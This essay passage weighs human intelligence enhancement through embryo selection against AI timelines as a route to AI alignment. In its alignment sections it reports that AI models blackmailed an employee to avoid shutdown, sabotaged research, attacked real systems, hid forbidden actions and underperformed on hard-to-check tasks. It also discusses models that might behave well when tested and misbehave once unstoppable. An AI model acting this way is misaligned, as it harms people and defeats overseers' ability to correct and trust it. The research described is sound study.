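Benson-Tilsen's defence of enhancement relies partly on a point close to Bostrom's first reason. Only a narrow range of possible AIs would be good for people, and developers may get a single attempt, so a good outcome takes more understanding than a bad one. He also addresses the worry about incentives. If society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, he argues, that is a serious problem in its own right, and solving it will take brainpower too. This answer is reasonable over a century or more, but over a few decades it assumes that enhanced people would correct the incentives before being drawn into the dangerous work themselves.

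His other replies are more distinctive, because they suggest that enhancement could slow capabilities work down:

- Smarter heads of AI companies might grasp the danger of what they were building. He admits that people are good at not understanding whatever threatens their income, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more vivid to them.
- An engineer can now dismiss outside critics as people who don't know the technology. That would be difficult if most of the ablest and best-informed people in the world were saying that nobody should build AGI.
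- Millions of gifted scientists working on cancer and ageing would weaken the case for building AGI to do the same job.

A commenter on the second essay doubted the first two of these. He estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, were trying to reduce the risk from AI, though all had had the chance to hear about it by then. A rough recalculation in the same thread put the number closer to 6 or 7 million. The commenter concluded that good judgement about large strategic questions has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would do little to improve that judgement, which is humanity's main weakness, while giving humanity harder problems.

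Benson-Tilsen called this a good question and said he was still thinking about it. He guessed he would still end up valuing enhancement highly, along with good parenting and a healthier intellectual culture for enhanced children to grow up in.

The commenter's figures are evidence against the idea that high intelligence is enough to make people work on safety. They are weaker evidence against Bostrom's claim, which was only that more able people are more likely to do so. If 1,000 people worked seriously on the problem and half of them had IQs above 145, about one in 14,000 people with IQs that high would be working on it, compared with one in 16 million of everybody else. But capabilities research recruits from the same group, so the useful comparison would be between the two fields, and neither side of the exchange makes it.

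### Whether enhanced people would be safe

The AI researcher Beren Millidge raised a different objection in November 2025. He imagined a society that uses iterated embryo selection, gene editing and artificial wombs to produce millions of people with IQs of perhaps 300. Everybody else would soon depend on these people's decisions, and he thinks ensuring that they had good values would be harder than aligning an AI. Developers can pause a model, restore an earlier version, inspect parts of its reasoning and copy the version that behaves best, but nobody can do these things to a person. Enhanced children would also differ from one another, and it would take about twenty years to learn how any of them had turned out.

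*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that modestly altered humans would be less risky than a new kind of mind, because similar minds raised in similar societies tend to have similar values. It adds that change would come slowly enough for governments to think about each step, and that enhanced children would grow up in many families, whereas a single company might control the most powerful AI. A commenter added that other enhanced people could restrain the occasional psychopath. The reply lists only the advantages of human enhancement, not those of AI.

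Millidge's objection concerns what enhanced researchers would want, not how quickly they would advance safety or capabilities. It is strongest for people far outside the known human range, but adults born after a single round of embryo selection would mostly resemble people society already knows how to live with.

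## Whether alignment needs rare insight, and whether enhanced people would arrive in time

Bostrom thinks the control problem demands rare ability largely because he believes trial and error can do little to solve it. In 2014 nobody could test that belief, because researchers had no general-purpose AI systems to experiment on. Now they do, and much alignment research consists of training a model one way, measuring how it behaves, and trying another.

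### Alignment by experiment

One such project took place at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude 4 models had behaved badly in some fictional tests. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and a remedy in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

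The team first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI facing a similar temptation and resisting it. The rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also gave the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the AI gives a careful answer. Training on them brought the rate down to about 1%. The team needed 28 times as much text to get the same result from examples in which the AI itself was tempted. In a separate experiment, the team cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% using documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs.

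These results count against Bostrom's premise as he stated it, because competent people with time and computing power made progress without having a theory first. The team considers its comparison of many versions of the training data one of the most important parts of the work, and it still can't fully explain why several of the methods succeed.

But the study also shows how trial and error can mislead. Training directly on situations like the tests improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. A team that looked only at the tests would have thought it had solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides misalignment without removing much of it.

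Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". His team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, finds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Experiments are also becoming harder to interpret because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

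AI systems can already do some of this experimental work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The AI searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the score to improve the next attempt. Its best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the AI human ideas to start from did not improve its results.

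If all alignment work were of this kind, there would be little need for enhanced people, since AI could supply the labour decades sooner. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, and they distinguish these from problems where a human judge might not notice a mistake. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that hardly seem to try when a task is very hard to check, especially when it is conceptual. Bostrom's premise therefore looks wrong for the measurable part of alignment but may still be right for the rest, and people still disagree about how much of the danger lies there.

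### The first critical try

Researchers who are pleased with the experiments don't think they have solved that part. Kutasov and colleagues call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem and don't know whether their methods will keep working as models improve. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models fairly well aligned and would find it hard to choose between the considered values of one Claude model and those of an average human. But he writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he is still very worried about future systems.

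Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A page on its website, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists. Knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from only believing you know, yet alchemists fooled themselves for centuries. Their mistakes did limited harm, and chemists eventually learned from them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, concludes that alignment is probably solvable, but that solving it "on the first critical try" is far beyond today's researchers.

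Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who can get a hard problem right from very little evidence, as Albert Einstein did when he worked out general relativity decades before satellite clocks could have revealed the effects he predicted. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting a clever idea to work when it would not. In valuing intelligence, Bostrom emphasised the ability to find a solution, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares care at least as much about recognising that one has not found it.

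Their argument depends on a sharp difference between AI systems that people can safely test and systems that could overpower humans. Researchers can retrain a weak model that misbehaves, but a much stronger one might recognise that it is being tested, behave well, and misbehave only once nobody could stop it. Someone who expects AI to improve in small steps could reply that each generation will teach researchers most of what they need to know about the next.

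Experiments give some support to both views. If training against blackmail doesn't prevent other misconduct by the same model, we can hardly assume it will work on a far more capable one. But training Claude to give ethical advice improved its conduct in quite different situations, and Anthropic saw improvements in every model it released with these methods, beginning with Claude Opus 4.5. These results are encouraging for the next model, but they are weak evidence that the methods would work on a superintelligence.

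### What embryo selection can now deliver

If alignment does need rare insight, it matters how much of it embryo selection could supply. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting among five embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points. They simulated the embryos from the DNA of randomly paired young Greek men and scored each embryo with a predictor that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ.

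This was far below the 11.5 points that Shulman and Bostrom had calculated for the best of ten embryos, mainly because they had assumed a perfect predictor. With five embryos instead of ten, their figure falls to 8.7 points. A score that explains 4.3% of the variation has an accuracy of only about 0.29 in the 2014 formula, which reduces the gain to 2.5 points.

Karavani and colleagues also tested selection on real siblings, though for height. They took 28 large families with grown children and asked what would have happened if the parents had chosen by genetic score. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five that child was shorter than the family's average. The height score explained about 24% of the variation, so it was a much better predictor than any score for IQ at the time.

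Geneticists have gathered data about as fast as Bostrom expected. He allowed five to ten years to collect a million genomes, and by 2018 a study of educational attainment had covered 1.1 million people. A score from that study explained 11% of the variation in schooling. But most of this accuracy disappears among siblings. The geneticist Sasha Gusev reports in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post on his blog The Infinitesimal, that a later education score explains 3.3% of the variation within families and an IQ score explains 4.9%.

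Gusev also argues that more data can't improve these scores much. A large study of siblings found that common variants account for only 14% of the variation in IQ within families, whereas the 2014 estimates assumed half. If that figure is right, selecting from ten embryos with even the best possible score built from common variants would gain about 6 IQ points.

Companies that sell the tests are more optimistic. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics offers predictions about height, eye colour and intelligence as well as about 2,000 hereditary diseases. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos.

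That number can't plausibly be the gain over a randomly chosen embryo, because it would exceed the 2014 ceiling. If it is the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten, the expected gain from choosing the best is half as large, about 7 points. The score would then have to explain about 19% of the variation in IQ, which is more than Gusev thinks common variants can explain.

| Source of the estimate | Share of IQ variation explained | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
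|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's ceiling | 50% | 11.5 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 score | 4.3% | about 3 points |
| The Infinitesimal, existing score | 4.9% | about 3.5 points |
| The Infinitesimal, best possible common-variant score | 14% | about 6 points |
| Nucleus Genomics, if 14.3 points is the full gap | 19% (implied) | about 7 points |

Gusev's limit might not be final, because it applies to scores built from common variants. Karavani and colleagues cite a family study that attributed more than half of the variation in cognitive ability to rare variants, which such scores miss. Sequencing whole genomes could capture some rare variants, but geneticists would need very large samples because few people carry each one.

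The differences in the table greatly affect the supply of exceptional people. Suppose parents used selection for one birth in ten, and everything else stayed the same. A gain of 2.5 points would increase the number of people with IQs above 145 by about 7%, which would hardly change either alignment or capabilities research. A gain of 6 points would increase the number by about 25%, and a gain of 11.5 points by about 85%.

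Polygenic embryo screening is far from being used in even one birth in ten. The literature review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that fertility clinics don't offer it as standard care and that professional societies have warned it isn't ready. Porneso (2026) adds in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called companies' promises of smarter children premature and reckless, while scientists are divided.

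Larger gains would require stem cell-derived gametes, and Karavani and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such techniques were not close to use in human reproduction. The reading list on Yudkowsky and Soares's companion page includes several newer schemes for repeated selection or editing, but these are only proposals. The gains would also be smaller if, as Gusev estimates, common variants explain only 14% of the variation. Embryos from one couple would then differ by a standard deviation of about 4 points instead of 7.5. By simple multiplication, five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add about 30 points, compared with 58 using the 2014 figures.

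### Twenty years against one

A child from an embryo selected in December 2026 would be born around September 2027 and turn 20 in 2047, since better genetics would not shorten childhood. Since 2014, forecasts for human-level AI have moved to well before the middle of the century.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, when the selected child would be a few months old.

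Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, then extrapolated from this and other trends in several ways. Most of the resulting dates fall between February 2027 and mid-2028.

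The exact year is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November a chance of under 4%. The model was badly wrong in August, and it could be wrong again in the other direction.

But we do not need an exact year to compare AI with enhancement. If the forecast were ten years too early, the child would be ten when AI overtook the best researchers. The forecast would have to be about twenty years too early for even the first selected people to be adults who could help, and much further off for there to be many of them or for any to be experienced scientists. If AI development continues at anything like its present pace, embryo selection will therefore have almost no effect on how the transition goes. For the same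 reason, there is much less cause to fear that enhanced people would speed up capabilities research.

### Halting AI first

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and want governments to shut down the companies building frontier AI, then invest in making humans smarter as one of several ways to use the time gained. On their website, they say that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". Even if medical advances produced enhanced researchers quickly, they don't expect those researchers to win a race against the AI industry, because a large number of them would need years or decades to work on alignment.

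Yudkowsky had doubts about enhancement in 2013 but now supports it. An enforced halt would partly reconcile these positions, because enhanced people could work on alignment during the halt but could not legally build more powerful AI.

The earlier worked model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a halt lasts 40 years, researchers complete one unit of safety work a year for the first 20, and enhanced adults then triple the pace. Researchers would complete 80 units by the end, compared with 40 without enhancement. Governments would also have 40 years to build institutions. Without a halt, if superintelligence were two years away, researchers would complete two units.

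The outcome then depends on whether the halt holds. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), it would have about a 55% chance of collapsing within 40 years. Enhancement could itself make the halt harder to maintain, because regulators would struggle to find the lone theorists Benson-Tilsen worries about. The concern that enhancement would speed up capabilities would return as an enforcement problem, and it would grow more serious just as the enhanced generation started work. However, the companion page suggests that smarter people would also be better at designing treaties and professional rules.

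A method that worked on adults would allow a much shorter halt. The reading list includes gene editing in the adult brain and devices that connect brains to computers, though it describes work on the devices as speculation. Yudkowsky and Soares report that several biotechnology researchers see promising near-term approaches to enhancement, but they say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. Gusev points to education as an alternative that raises IQ without genetic testing, but nobody has shown that more schooling could produce the kind of ability Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for.

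They also acknowledge that a group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power. They would choose people who were visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly, and have them work in an institution with well-designed incentives.

### The case for direct alignment work

One objection is that the money and talent would do more good in alignment research now. Alignment research can help whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2060, while embryo selection can help only if it arrives after the late 2040s. If the chance of that were one in ten (again an invented figure), then to break even, a pound spent on embryo selection would have to do ten times as much good in those cases as a pound spent on alignment research does on average.

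A halt weakens this objection but does not remove it, because today's researchers would have the extra decades too, and Muehlhauser thought people like them could succeed given enough time. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that extra years do little for people who can't tell a real solution from an attractive mistake. They also doubt that AI could do the work instead, because an AI able to solve what the best humans can't would already be dangerous, and nobody would know how to check its proposals. The work of the automated researchers of 2026 can be checked only because they work on failures that a benchmark can score.

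A halt would also make insight more important. Researchers could continue to experiment on existing models, but they could not learn from stronger ones, so they would have to rely more on theory to work out how to align superintelligence. That would suit enhanced researchers better than the present situation does. But the halt has to come first, and it would also give unenhanced researchers more time. Yudkowsky and Soares also put the halt first. They invite people who reject human enhancement to join them in stopping AI, and to argue afterwards about whether governments should ban enhancement or subsidise it.
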